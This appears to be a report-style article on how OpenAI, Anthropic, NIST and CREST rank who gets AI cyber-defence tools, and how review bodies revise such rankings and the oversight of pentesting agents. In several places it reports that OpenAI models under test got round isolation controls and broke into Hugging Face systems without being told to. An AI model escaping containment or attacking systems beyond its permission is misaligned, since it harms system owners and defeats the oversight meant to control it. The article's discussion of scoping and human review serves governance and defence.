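# Statements of priorities for AI-driven cyber defence and the bodies that revise them

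## What a statement of priorities for AI-driven defence is, and what a review body does

AI-driven defence is the use of AI systems to find and fix software flaws, detect intrusions and respond to attacks. A statement of priorities for AI-driven defence is a published text in which an organisation says what it will do first with those systems, for whom, and within what limits. AI developers and the security industry published several such statements in 2025 and 2026. The systems and the attackers both change quickly, so a statement can go out of date within months and need revising. A standing review body is a permanent group that examines the statement and either proposes changes or decides on them. "Defence" here mostly means the security of computers and networks, although defence ministries have also published principles for AI and set up review panels.

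### The four tasks, and dual use

Nearly all software contains mistakes, and the first task is to find the ones that let an outsider take control of the machine that runs it. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that CERT Polska, Poland's national team for computer emergencies, searched the operating system of MikroTik routers with OpenAI's models and identified six flaws with their help. Researchers directed the search and tested the findings on real systems. Such testing is a large part of the work. Grant Bourzikas, the security chief of the internet company Cloudflare, complained that a model asked to find bugs will report some "whether the code has any or not", according to R&D World's *Defenders have months, not years, to prepare for AI-powered hacking*.

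The second task is writing a patch, a small change to the program that closes the flaw. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes Aardvark, a tool that scans code for flaws and proposes patches for the program's maintainers to adopt.

NIST, the US standards institute, lists threat detection and automated incident response among the defensive uses of AI, and these cover the other two tasks. To detect an intrusion, a model might read a hospital's login records and flag a nurse's account that has begun copying thousands of patient files at three in the morning. To respond, the system might lock the account, disconnect the nurse's laptop from the network and page an engineer.

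A capability is dual-use if it serves attackers as well as defenders, and flaw-finding is unusually dual-use. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the developer Anthropic, reads through a program's source code, picks out the places most likely to break and tests each one. The model's report on a flaw includes a working exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to break in. Maintainers want the exploit as proof that the flaw is real, but a criminal could use the same file unchanged. Detection and response are less useful for attack, though an intruder who knows what a detector looks for can try to evade it.

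A statement of priorities needs to limit what AI systems may do as well as who may use them, because misuse by people is only part of the danger. During OpenAI's internal security tests in 2026, models with reduced safeguards got round the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that nobody had told the models to target the company.

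Developers have mostly responded to the dual-use problem with trusted access, which gives vetted defenders more capable or less restricted models than the public gets. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic's Project Glasswing opened Mythos Preview to a selected group of large US organisations. A developer that limits access in this way has to choose who gets it first.

### Principles, priorities and standards

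Texts about AI and security come in three kinds, which their publishers often mix. A principle expresses a value. A priority ranks things that an organisation cannot do all at once. A standard sets a requirement that an assessor can check. Here is an invented sentence of each kind, all on the subject of AI-written patches:

- Principle: "Competent people stay in charge of every change that an AI system makes to a client's software."
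- Priority: "While we have too few engineers to check every AI-written patch at once, they check patches for hospitals and water utilities before all others."
- Standard: "A named engineer approves each AI-written patch before it goes live, and the company keeps the signed record for two years."

A company could sign the principle and then do almost anything, because "in charge" is vague. A bank can tell from the priority that its patches will wait. The standard doesn't set an order of work, but an assessor can ask for the signed records and count the gaps.

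Published texts include examples of each. CREST, a membership body for security-testing and similar firms, has a principle that "suitably competent personnel retain oversight of AI-enabled activities". OpenAI's action plan *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) promises to prioritise key sectors "starting with the financial sector", which is a ranking. The requirements for CREST's first accreditation for AI-enabled services are a standard. Simpson (2026), announcing the accreditation, described them as independently assessable and as a step on from voluntary commitments. Nick Benson, CREST's chief executive, had argued for that step when CREST launched a charter built on its principles. He told Infosecurity Magazine, in *New AI Security Charter Backed by Over 70 Cyber Firms*, that the industry had to move "rapidly beyond the principles".

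The labels in published texts don't reliably describe their contents. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter from August 2026, offers three "principles", among them that more defenders should have capable AI. Its clearest ranking comes later, where it asks governments to direct funding first to essential services short of staff or money. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* is voluntary, yet it calls its contents "requirements" in one sentence and "principles" a few lines later. Anyone who wants to hold an organisation to its text first has to work out what kind of statement each sentence makes.

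The sorting also helps whoever revises the text. Values of the kind CREST lists probably change slowly, but a ranking depends on what is scarce, which can change within months. A developer that has places for twenty defenders in April may have places for two thousand by autumn. Most of a review body's work is therefore likely to be revising the ranking.

A statement should leave some rules unranked, as fixed limits that no competing priority may override. One such limit would be "We never run an AI system against a network without its owner's permission." It would hold even if a hospital's supplier was slow to answer a request for permission during an attack.

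A related kind of document is the safety framework, an AI developer's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for security if it can write working attacks on well-defended systems through flaws that nobody has yet patched, or if it can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions. The framework covers how the developer protects a model at that level, but not which defenders should have it first.

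### How a review works

Suppose a security company publishes a statement in January saying it will offer its flaw-finding model to hospitals first, then to water utilities, then to banks. The company also commits to reviewing the statement every six months. This period is the review interval, the longest the statement may stand before someone must examine it again.

In March a rival gives away a model that finds flaws just as well. The company's statement lists such a release as a revision trigger, so the review body meets in March instead of July. A revision trigger is an event or measured threshold that starts a review before the interval ends. The members reason that most hospitals have technical staff who can run the free model, that small water utilities have none, and that attackers now have the model too. They recommend moving the utilities to the top of the list. Management may dislike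 this, perhaps because hospitals have already signed contracts, but if the company has accepted a duty to reply, management has to answer in writing.

Some official documents already have review intervals of this sort. *Product Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT) Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), schedules a review between October and December each year, for publication the following February. A change in the threat in early January would therefore reach the published text about thirteen months later. That may be fine for a document on product testing, but it looks slow for a ranking of who gets AI tools. In The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*, a former intelligence official makes the general point that events can overtake a three-year defensive posture before its first review. Triggers exist to cover that gap, and the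 capability levels in a safety framework are obvious candidates for them.

### Four features on which review bodies differ

Review bodies differ first in whether they advise or decide. Management may decline advice, but a deciding body's decisions bind the organisation. In December 2025 OpenAI announced the Frontier Risk Council, which would advise the company on the boundary between useful capability and potential misuse. Advisers are easier to recruit because they can keep their other jobs, and responsibility stays with the managers who must answer for the result. However, managers are most tempted to ignore advice when following it would mean giving up the most. A deciding body removes that temptation, but its members need time, staff and access to secrets, and someone has to answer for their mistakes.

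Review bodies can also be made up of employees, outsiders or, in many cases, both. The safety committee that OpenAI set up in May 2024 included its chief scientist and head of security, and the company said it would consult outsiders such as Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (Bajwa and Sriram, 2024). Employees know what the models can do and can read test results that the company will not release, but they are judging their own work and that of their colleagues. Outsiders avoid this problem, but many of those who know enough about cyber defence to serve on a review body are employed by firms that want trusted access for themselves.

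Who appoints the members, and who can remove them, may matter more than the body's formal powers. If a chief executive can dismiss a member right after an unwelcome vote, a body with the power to decide could be weaker than an advisory one whose members serve fixed terms. Members appointed by a board, a regulator or a professional association are somewhat more independent of the managers they review.

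The last feature is publication. When a body publishes its advice, outsiders can see what management declined and whether it met any duty to reply. Organisations have a good security reason to keep some material secret, since a candid review might list the sectors with the weakest protection. One compromise is to publish the recommendation and the reply immediately and hold back the technical detail until the fixes are released.

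OpenAI's December announcement answered the first of these questions, and most of the second, for its council. The members were to be experienced defenders and security practitioners working with the company's own teams. The announcement did not say who would choose them or whether anyone outside the company would read their advice.

### Why the question became pressing in 2025 and 2026

Models improved at security work within months. OpenAI's scores on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. In its April 2026 plan, OpenAI wrote of "a limited window of time to get it right", and on 22 June the cyber agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned that models capable of serious exploitation were months from broad availability. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity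 threats* (Crellin, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies signed the August open letter, which also opens by referring to a limited window. If there is such a window, the order in which defenders get tools matters a great deal, because the last to get them may do so after attackers have theirs. The window's length is uncertain. In May, Lee Klarich of the security company Palo Alto Networks put it at three to five months, as R&D World reported, which would have closed it by October, but on 21 October OpenAI still described it as open. Several of the companies that speak of the window also sell the tools. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, reported that Mythos had found one confirmed low-severity flaw in curl's 178,000 lines of code and called the model's rollout a "marketing stunt".

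### What each kind of evidence can show

Published texts are good evidence of what an organisation promised and what it chose to leave out, but poor evidence of what it did. In *Daybreak for frontline defenders*, OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its security tools, aimed for defenders to use it within six months, and put operators of essential services first. Only later records could establish who received the access and whether it helped them.

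Theory can show what follows from assumptions, for instance how stale a statement becomes if threats change every quarter and reviews come once a year, but it takes measurement to find out whether threats change that often. Case histories show that an arrangement has worked or failed at least once, and often how. But there are few of them, people tend to write up the striking ones, and a central bank differs from a software company in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference produced the result.

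Experiments come closest to showing cause and effect. The most relevant one is a natural experiment, in which a researcher studies the effects of a change that someone else made. Mosk compared the firms in Project Glasswing with technology firms in China, which Anthropic's terms bar from using its models. The Glasswing firms more than doubled their disclosures of software flaws relative to the Chinese firms, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Independent researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and moved to other companies' software, so the decision about who got the tool first also changed where people without it worked.

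Mosk also found that the share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from a base of 1.4%, while the number of exploited flaws did not change. The share can fall simply because firms disclose more flaws, so the finding is better evidence that the extra disclosures brought no wave of new attacks than that attacks declined. Mosk acknowledges that Anthropic picked the firms, that the Chinese firms disclose flaws under different rules, and that a vendor's patch protects nobody until users install it. The study tests the effect of access to a model, not the effect of Anthropic writing down its priorities or of anyone reviewing them.

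Surveys record what people report about themselves. CREST's research found that 69% of penetration-testing providers (firms that clients hire to attack their systems and report the weaknesses) already use AI. This gives a fair idea of how common the practice is, but doesn't measure how well the firms supervise it. Audits go further because an assessor looks at records and procedures, but they require a standard to audit against. The standard in this field is very new, and Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* names the first ten companies to pass. A pass shows that a firm met the requirements when it was assessed. It doesn't show whether meeting them leads firms to suffer or cause fewer breaches, and the firms that applied first may well have been careful already.

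No known study has tested a statement of priorities and a review body together in AI-driven defence, and the texts are so recent that there has been little time to study them. For now, much of the case for having both rests on an analogy with older institutions, which is weak in at least one way. A central bank's rate-setters can judge their decisions against a new inflation figure every month, but a company that defends hospitals has no equivalent figure because nobody can count the attacks that never took place.

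## Published statements: who gets the tools and what is fixed first

Four published texts deal most directly with whom AI-driven defence will help first. They are OpenAI's action plan of April 2026, the open letter of August 2026, Anthropic's announcements about Project Glasswing, and NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile. OpenAI and Anthropic rank defenders, the letter's signatories mostly rank where money and help should go, and NIST ranks security outcomes inside a single organisation. All four contain much less about which of the flaws found by the new tools should be repaired first, although by autumn 2026 repairing flaws had become slower than finding them.

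### How OpenAI orders defenders

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, published on 29 April, has five pillars: access for defenders, coordination with governments and other developers, the security of OpenAI's own models, control over how customers use those models, and help for ordinary people. Nearly all of its ranking of priorities is in the first pillar, and most of its limits are in the fourth.

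The first pillar is based on Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, which has tiers based on trust, need and how much good the user could do. Someone who wants to harden their own code is near the bottom, and an organisation that can protect many others is near the top. In every tier, users must accept stronger vetting, monitoring and security commitments to use a more powerful model or a more permissive one (one that refuses fewer requests). The plan doesn't list the checks for each tier, so applicants can't tell from it what evidence to prepare.

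OpenAI says it will prioritise firms whose defensive work can protect thousands or millions of downstream users, such as cloud providers and security platforms. One repair in a cloud platform protects every customer on it. OpenAI will also prioritise key sectors, beginning with finance, which it describes as a prime target and as critical to stability. Many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities can't run such models themselves, so OpenAI intends to reach them through intermediaries, including programmes supported by CISA, the US government's civilian cyber agency, and firms that manage security for clients.

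These orderings can conflict. Suppose a regional bank with 40,000 customers and a company that writes control software for 900 water utilities both apply for the last available place. The bank ranks higher by sector but the software company ranks higher by downstream users, and the plan has no rule for choosing between them. OpenAI asks governments to help identify the sectors where its models would do the most good, so it may regard "finance first" as provisional.

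The intermediary route is sensible, but the smallest organisations, such as rural hospitals, benefit only after their security providers have gained access, trained their staff and decided to spend time on them rather than on larger clients. Left to themselves, providers will probably start with the clients who pay most. OpenAI could set conditions for access, such as a minimum share of work for small public services, but the plan doesn't include any.

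Under the second pillar, governments and AI companies would share threat information through a real-time hub, which OpenAI thinks government could lead in setting up. The third pillar guards against theft of the models by outsiders or staff, because access rules can't restrict whoever holds a stolen model. It doesn't cover models that break out of their test environment, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face incident. The fifth pillar offers advice to the public, who already send ChatGPT more than 15 million messages a month asking whether something is a scam.

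Under the fourth pillar, OpenAI could tighten access after launch by blocking more requests, adding friction to accounts, cutting quotas, making users prove their identity again, moving them to a lower tier or removing them. This lets the company act within hours, faster than any committee could. But apart from detected abuse, the only condition for using these measures is that "risk increases", and the plan has no measure of risk. As a result, a hospital's security provider can't predict when it might lose a tool it depends on, and an outsider can't judge whether OpenAI should have tightened access sooner.

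### Need, reach and the size of the harm

The signatories of the August letter put need first. The letter, which OpenAI hosts on its website, sets duties for four groups:

- **Every organisation** should treat cyber defence as urgently as a live incident, second only to critical operations. It should use cheaper models for broad coverage and save the most capable ones for the hardest problems.
- **Security companies and their technology partners** should test defences continuously, make their tools usable by operators of essential services and help those operators check that repairs work.
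- **Governments** should coordinate the response, fund essential services that lack staff or money, speed up trusted access and impose costs on attackers.
- **AI developers** should provide models, money and training, and make it possible to trace which AI agent did what.

The letter ends with a request to start with "the teams protecting essential services" and doesn't mention banks. OpenAI had started with finance four months earlier. The two positions are compatible if finance comes first for access, because banks can use the tools immediately, and utilities come first for subsidy, because they can't pay. Neither text makes that distinction, so a review body comparing them would need to ask whether OpenAI had changed its mind about finance or was ranking something else.

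The letter also proposes three measures of progress: how many organisations are protected, how quickly defenders contain attacks, and whether fixes work. The last is the easiest to check, because a tester can repeat the original attack on the repaired system. Measuring containment speed requires incident records that many victims would prefer to keep private. The number of organisations protected is the vaguest measure. A hospital could count as protected when it receives an account, when it first scans its systems or when it has closed the serious flaws, and the totals would differ enormously. The letter sets no targets and names nobody to collect the figures. The measures appear only among the duties of security companies, so they do not cover governments or AI developers.

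Anthropic set its priorities by how much harm an attack could do. It announced *Project Glasswing* (2026) on 7 April with eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits for Claude Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It chose these organisations because their systems make up a very large part of what attackers worldwide can target.

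Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) made the criterion more exact in June, when the company added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. The new group included more organisations from power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A number like this is an improvement on "critical" because someone can dispute it, but Anthropic made the estimates itself and didn't publish the working.

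Ranking by reach, as OpenAI does in part, and ranking by the size of the harm usually give similar lists. Ranking by need gives a very different list. A water company serving 8,000 people comes last under Anthropic's criterion and close to first under the letter's. Either order is defensible. If every water company uses the same flawed software, it is best for the firm that wrote it to fix the flaw once. But the small company may also have a badly configured network or a password that nobody has changed in ten years, and the software firm can't fix those.

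### NIST ranks outcomes

NIST addresses what an organisation that already has the tools should do with them first. Its Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary catalogue of security outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) propose priorities among those outcomes for three areas of work. "Secure" means protecting the organisation's own AI systems, "Defend" means using AI in defence, and "Thwart" means withstanding attackers who use AI.

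A hospital's security manager might use such a profile to decide whether to spend the next month listing the hospital's AI systems or having a model sort security alerts. An AI developer couldn't use it to decide whether to help the hospital before a bank, so it complements the other texts. It could be especially useful to small organisations that receive tools through an intermediary and have nobody to plan their use.

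The current version is an "initial preliminary draft" from December 2025. NIST took comments until 30 January 2026 and held three online working sessions in April and May. In mid-November, NIST's project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The priorities are also provisional, since Megas and colleagues asked commenters how AI-specific considerations should affect each outcome's priority. NIST wrote the draft almost four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so some priorities may need to be reconsidered before the profile is final.

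### The dispute over access

OpenAI wrote its April plan partly to argue against limiting powerful models to "a very small number of approved partners". It named no company, but Anthropic had announced Project Glasswing three weeks earlier. OpenAI argues that capabilities spread quickly, so attackers will get comparable models whatever any one developer does. It adds that many attackers don't need the best model, since a middling one already helps them write convincing emails and search for weak systems. On this view, restricting the best models does little to slow attackers and leaves most defenders with worse tools. OpenAI instead proposes broad access, with stricter checks for more powerful models.

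Anthropic's own figures support this argument. In June Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) put the number with access that month at just over 200 companies and governments, or about one in a thousand at best. Axios also reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. When places are scarce and the criteria are partly private, some may go to whoever lobbies best. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received Mythos 5 after a three-month delay, according to Tweakers' *Europese cyberwaakhond kan Mythos 5 na maanden vertraging testen*. Both Anthropic and the US government had restricted access to Mythos, so Anthropic's policy doesn't explain all of that delay.

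The case for restricting access begins with dual use. A defender and a criminal may type the same request, so good safeguards are hard to build. In an update from 22 May with the same main title as the launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic argued that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Only a limited number of organisations can repair the software that everyone uses. If they get the model first, they can fix many flaws before attackers have anything comparable. Each additional user outside that group adds some risk of misuse or theft and, on average, contributes fewer repairs to widely used code. Anthropic never proposed permanent restrictions. In June it expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and it wanted to use that time for repairs.

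Both companies expect the capability to spread and want defenders to have it first. They differ on how long the head start will last and how much a small group can repair in that time. If attackers get equivalent models within three months, a tight restriction harms defenders a great deal and brings very little benefit. If attackers need a year and the chosen firms use that time well, restriction looks much better.

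The results from 2026 give some support to both approaches but don't settle the matter. Mosk found that the Glasswing firms disclosed far more flaws and still fixed them as quickly as before, which supports Anthropic's approach, at least among large companies with many engineers. Anthropic also reported that business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker and publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It attributed the speed largely to these firms repairing their own code. These customers' results support OpenAI's view that many defenders can do useful work if they have capable tools.

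Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports a study by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, covering the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, about the same as the rate for all flaws. Wider use of AI among defenders evidently hadn't turned up unusually dangerous flaws. But a criminal who finds a flaw with AI doesn't submit it for credit, so the study can't show how much attackers gained from AI. It also can't show what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

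Restricting access has also made the evidence harder to check. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that the company was asking people to take its figures on trust. Anthropic has good reason to withhold details, because publishing an unpatched flaw would put users at risk. But outsiders therefore can't examine the main benefit claimed for the project until long after the decision about access.

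### How far practice has converged

By October 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's access schemes looked much alike, mainly because Anthropic had changed its own. Axios reported in June that OpenAI was already vetting users for a two-tier system and that Anthropic was planning a formal programme. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that Anthropic opened the security capabilities of Mythos 5 to more defenders in August, partly through security companies. On 6 October, Anthropic introduced three tiers and moved the Glasswing members into the highest.

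Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out what each tier allows. Defense Access covers work such as responding to incidents and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply for it with a passport or similar document, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Red Team Access is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission. It requires background checks and evidence of professional competence, and covers up to 75 users. Specialized Access is for authorised testing of systems such as power grids and flight software. It covers up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

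This is close to the rule in OpenAI's April plan that more permissive access requires stronger checks, and Anthropic specifies the checks for each tier. Security firms can apply to use the models on behalf of clients, much like OpenAI's intermediaries. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" when it sees violations, similar to OpenAI's measures for tightening access. Every tier has the same fixed limits, including bans on extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage.

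The two companies may still differ in whom they approve and how quickly, but neither has published this information. The tiers are based on the kind of work applicants do, whereas the Glasswing criterion was how many people an attack would hurt. Anthropic states that running critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify an organisation for the highest tier, and that most such operators belong in the lowest. That is reasonable if the tiers only match tools to tasks. But reviewers' time is still scarce, so a ranking is now needed for reviewing applications rather than for access to the models. Red Team applications were taking longer than the two-week target because of demand, and the programme's rules don't cover whether a water utility's testers go ahead of a retailer's.

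### Why finding and fixing need separate rankings

After a search finds a flaw, people still have to confirm it, judge how serious it is, report it, write a patch and get every user to install the patch. AI has made the search much easier but has helped less with the later steps. Ranking only who gets the search tool therefore sets no priorities for most of the process.

In Glasswing's search of open-source software, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects by 22 May. The model had reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 and confirmed 90.6% of those as real. Cloudflare's security chief had complained about models that report bugs whether or not they exist, but according to Anthropic, Cloudflare's team considered this model's false-alarm rate better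 than that of human testers.

The severity ratings were less reliable. The assessors confirmed only 62.4% of the 1,752 as high or critical, so more than a third were either false alarms or less serious than the model estimated. A maintainer who fixed flaws in the order of the model's ratings would often be working on the wrong one. Anthropic didn't explain how it chose the 1,752, so the rates for the rest could differ.

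Repairs lagged far behind discovery. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Another 827 confirmed flaws had not yet been reported. Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only flaws already patched, and the difficult ones may still have been open. It noted that maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period before disclosure and that some patches appear without announcement. It also acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

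Fixes remained far behind reports as the project went on. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted 1,596 flaws of all severities reported to maintainers by 22 May, of which 97 were confirmed as patched. Five months into the project, VulnCheck counted 202 fixed, 2,096 reported but not confirmed as fixed, and 245 withdrawn. If both organisations counted the same records, maintainers received about nine new reports for every additional confirmed fix. Only 9.8% of the model's findings had reached a maintainer. That percentage makes the project look worse than it was because it includes findings that nobody has checked, but those findings don't affect the ratio of reports to fixes.

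Suppose a security team finds 300 genuine flaws a month and its engineers can fix 60. The backlog grows by 240 a month and reaches 1,440 after six months, which would take the engineers two years to fix. If a better model lets the team find 600 a month, the backlog grows by 540 a month. If the team instead doubles its engineers, the backlog grows by 180 a month. The backlog keeps growing in both cases, so the order of repair matters more than the exact number of flaws found.

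If 60 of the 300 are serious, engineers who take reports in order of arrival will fix about 12 serious flaws a month and leave 48, so 288 will be open after six months. Engineers who take the serious ones first will have none open at the end of any month. The total backlog is the same in both cases. Fixing serious flaws first requires accurate severity ratings, so checking the model's ratings is one of the more valuable things a person can do.

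Zorz (2026), in *EU cyber scores look healthy*, reports that 45% of IT service providers in an ENISA survey published in November took more than three months to patch critical systems. These providers often run systems for other organisations, so their delays may affect many clients. In *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU's own institutions, cites Google's estimate that attackers now start exploiting a newly disclosed flaw an average of seven days before its patch exists.

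That figure is easy to misread beside Garrity's 1.3% because it averages only the flaws that attackers exploit, which are a small minority. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could also pull it well below zero. Together, the two figures suggest that most flaws are never exploited and that the few exceptions are often under attack before a patch is available. This is a strong reason to rank repairs by evidence of attack as well as by severity. A team with three months' worth of patches to install should use this week to install the ones that stop current attacks.

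Organisations that ENISA (2026) consulted expected more frequent patches to cause more interruptions to service, and they worried about old systems whose makers will soon stop supporting them. A hospital, for example, can't restart its patient records system every day. For systems that can't be patched without disrupting essential services, the August letter recommends other protections, which might mean disconnecting a machine from the internet. A ranking of what to fix first therefore has to include flaws that have no patch, or it will leave out the oldest systems.

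A statement of priorities could address all this with two lists, one for finding flaws and one for fixing them. The list for finding would begin with widely used code whose owners have engineers ready to repair it. The list for fixing would begin with flaws that attackers are using, then serious flaws that anyone on the internet can reach, and it would assign someone to write each patch and someone to install it. The statement might also promise not to send maintainers more reports than they can handle, except for flaws already under attack. Critics could fairly reply that unreported flaws leave software vulnerable, that attackers may find them independently, and that the finder's private store of them would be a tempting target for theft. Paying for more maintainers would avoid the choice between overloading them and withholding reports.

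Anthropic partly accepted the point in June, when it said it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches into use. Its funding has mostly been model credits rather than cash. At launch it committed up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations, and the fund it announced in August to help open-source developers fix flaws consists of $35 million in credits. Credits help because models can draft patches and sort reports, but they don't pay volunteers to take time off work to check the drafts.

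### What the texts leave out

The table compares the texts on five things that a review body would need. OpenAI's April plan names neither a review date nor a review body, although OpenAI had announced its Frontier Risk Council four months earlier. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days of Glasswing's launch and published its first update after 45 days. It also suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the work, but gave no date.

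| Text | Scope | Ranking | Measures of success | Owner | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April action plan | Cyber defence in the US and allied countries | Firms with many downstream users; finance first among sectors; small operators through intermediaries | None | OpenAI, with no named person or committee in charge | None |
| OpenAI, August open letter | All organisations, with duties for four groups | Essential services short of staff or money | Three, without targets | None | None |
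| Anthropic, Project Glasswing | Critical software, including open source | Number of people an attack could affect | No targets, but published counts of flaws found, confirmed and patched | Anthropic, perhaps an independent body later | One public report due within 90 days; none for the choice of partners |
| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | Verified security professionals | By type of work; no order within the queue | Target times for answering applications | Anthropic, with the US government for the highest tier | None |
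| Megas and colleagues, Cyber AI Profile | Any organisation that uses AI or faces attackers who do | Proposed priorities among security outcomes | Target outcomes that organisations can assess themselves against | NIST | Comments closed in January 2026; next draft pending |

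## Published statements: ethical limits, human oversight and accountability

An organisation with AI security tools has to decide what they may do, who supervises them and who answers for the damage if they go wrong. The security-testing body CREST published nine principles on these matters in 2026. The UK Ministry of Defence, NATO and the Australian Department of Defence each have their own principles, but CREST's are the closest to everyday cyber defence.

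### The nine CREST principles

CREST last updated its text on 22 May 2026. The wording is general, so an invented example helps. A hospital hires a penetration-testing firm to attack its 400 computers over two weeks and report the weaknesses. The firm uses an AI agent, a model that chooses and carries out its own next steps. The agent scans a machine, finds an old program, looks for a way in and tries it.

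Under "accountability and governance", the firm must define what the agent is for and assess how it could affect the hospital's services. The firm needs tighter controls around the pharmacy system than around the staff newsletter, because a pharmacy crash would stop prescriptions, while a newsletter crash would do little harm. Under "transparency of use", the firm must tell the hospital about the agent, even if another company made it, and explain its limitations and risks.

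"Documentation and auditability" calls for records that let someone else trace what the agent did. The firm would log each command, the time, the machine and the tester who approved it. If a hospital database fails, the log can show whether the agent caused the failure. The firm also has to record how it checked the agent's findings. Jones (2026), in *CREST Research*, describes a February 2026 roundtable in Abu Dhabi where senior staff from member firms named weak audit trails and unclear liability among the main risks. The two risks are closely linked because liability is very hard to establish without a log.

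"Boundaries and control" covers both authorised scope and human oversight. The scope of a test is the set of systems that their owner has allowed the firm to attack. The firm would give the agent a list of the 400 computers and, because a model can misread or ignore instructions, also block its traffic to every other machine with equipment the agent can't reconfigure. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models got round technical controls as well. If the agent finds a password on a hospital server that also opens an outside laboratory's computers, it has to stop there, even though a criminal would use the password, because the hospital can't give permission for the laboratory's machines. The firm then reports the password.

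Under the oversight principle, competent people must review the agent's output, challenge its decisions and step in where needed. "The AI guard rail is me," one participant told the Abu Dhabi roundtable. That works well when a tester reads a report drafted by AI, but badly when an agent takes 2,000 actions an hour. At five seconds per action, a tester would need almost three hours to check one hour's work. The firm therefore has to decide how closely to check each kind of action. It might let the agent scan freely, require a tester's approval for every break-in and every change to data, and check a sample of the rest. The principle leaves these choices to the firm, although they largely determine how much oversight there is.

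Two of the principles protect the client's information. An agent that breaks into a hospital server may read patient records, and if it runs on another company's model, it may send those records to that company's computers, perhaps abroad. Under "data handling, sovereignty and client control", the firm must tell the hospital whether this could happen and whether anyone may train models on the data. The firm may use and store the data only as agreed. A careful firm would go further and have the agent count the records it could open, without copying any. "Security and confidentiality" also protects the agent's prompts and reports, which together amount to instructions for breaking into the hospital.

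"Secure development of AI tooling" requires a firm that builds or adapts its own agent to maintain it throughout its life. This should include retesting the agent when the underlying model changes, since a new version may behave differently. "Supply chain assurance" requires the firm to identify the outside companies it depends on, assess the risks they bring and tell the client about the dependencies that matter. Participants at the roundtable worried about products that add very little to somebody else's model, and this principle would make a seller disclose its reliance on that model if it could affect the client.

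The last principle, "resilience and business continuity", covers what happens when the AI fails. If the model's supplier withdraws access on the sixth day, when the agent has tested 150 machines, human testers can't cover the other 250 in time. A reasonable fallback would be to test the 40 that matter most and tell the hospital which 210 nobody tested. The firm also has to clean up, because an agent that stops halfway may leave behind a test account or a disabled alarm. The testers can undo these only if the log shows where they are.

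Qualifiers such as "proportionate", "where practical" and "where appropriate" appear throughout the text. Most are reasonable, because the principles have to suit both a firm that drafts reports with a chatbot and one that runs autonomous attacks. The weakest is in CREST's requirement that AI stay within client-agreed scope "where relevant". Scope is always relevant in a penetration test, so a separate rule for testing could drop the qualifier.

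### From charter to accreditation

CREST first asked firms for public support. News reports disagree about when it launched its AI Charter. Infosecurity Magazine gave the date as 9 July, but CREST's own announcement, *60+ cybersecurity organisations become founding signatories of the CREST AI Charter* (Simpson, 2026), is from 12 June. Simpson counted about 60 signatories in 15 countries. The number had reached 73 by 9 July and passed 100 by the end of that month.

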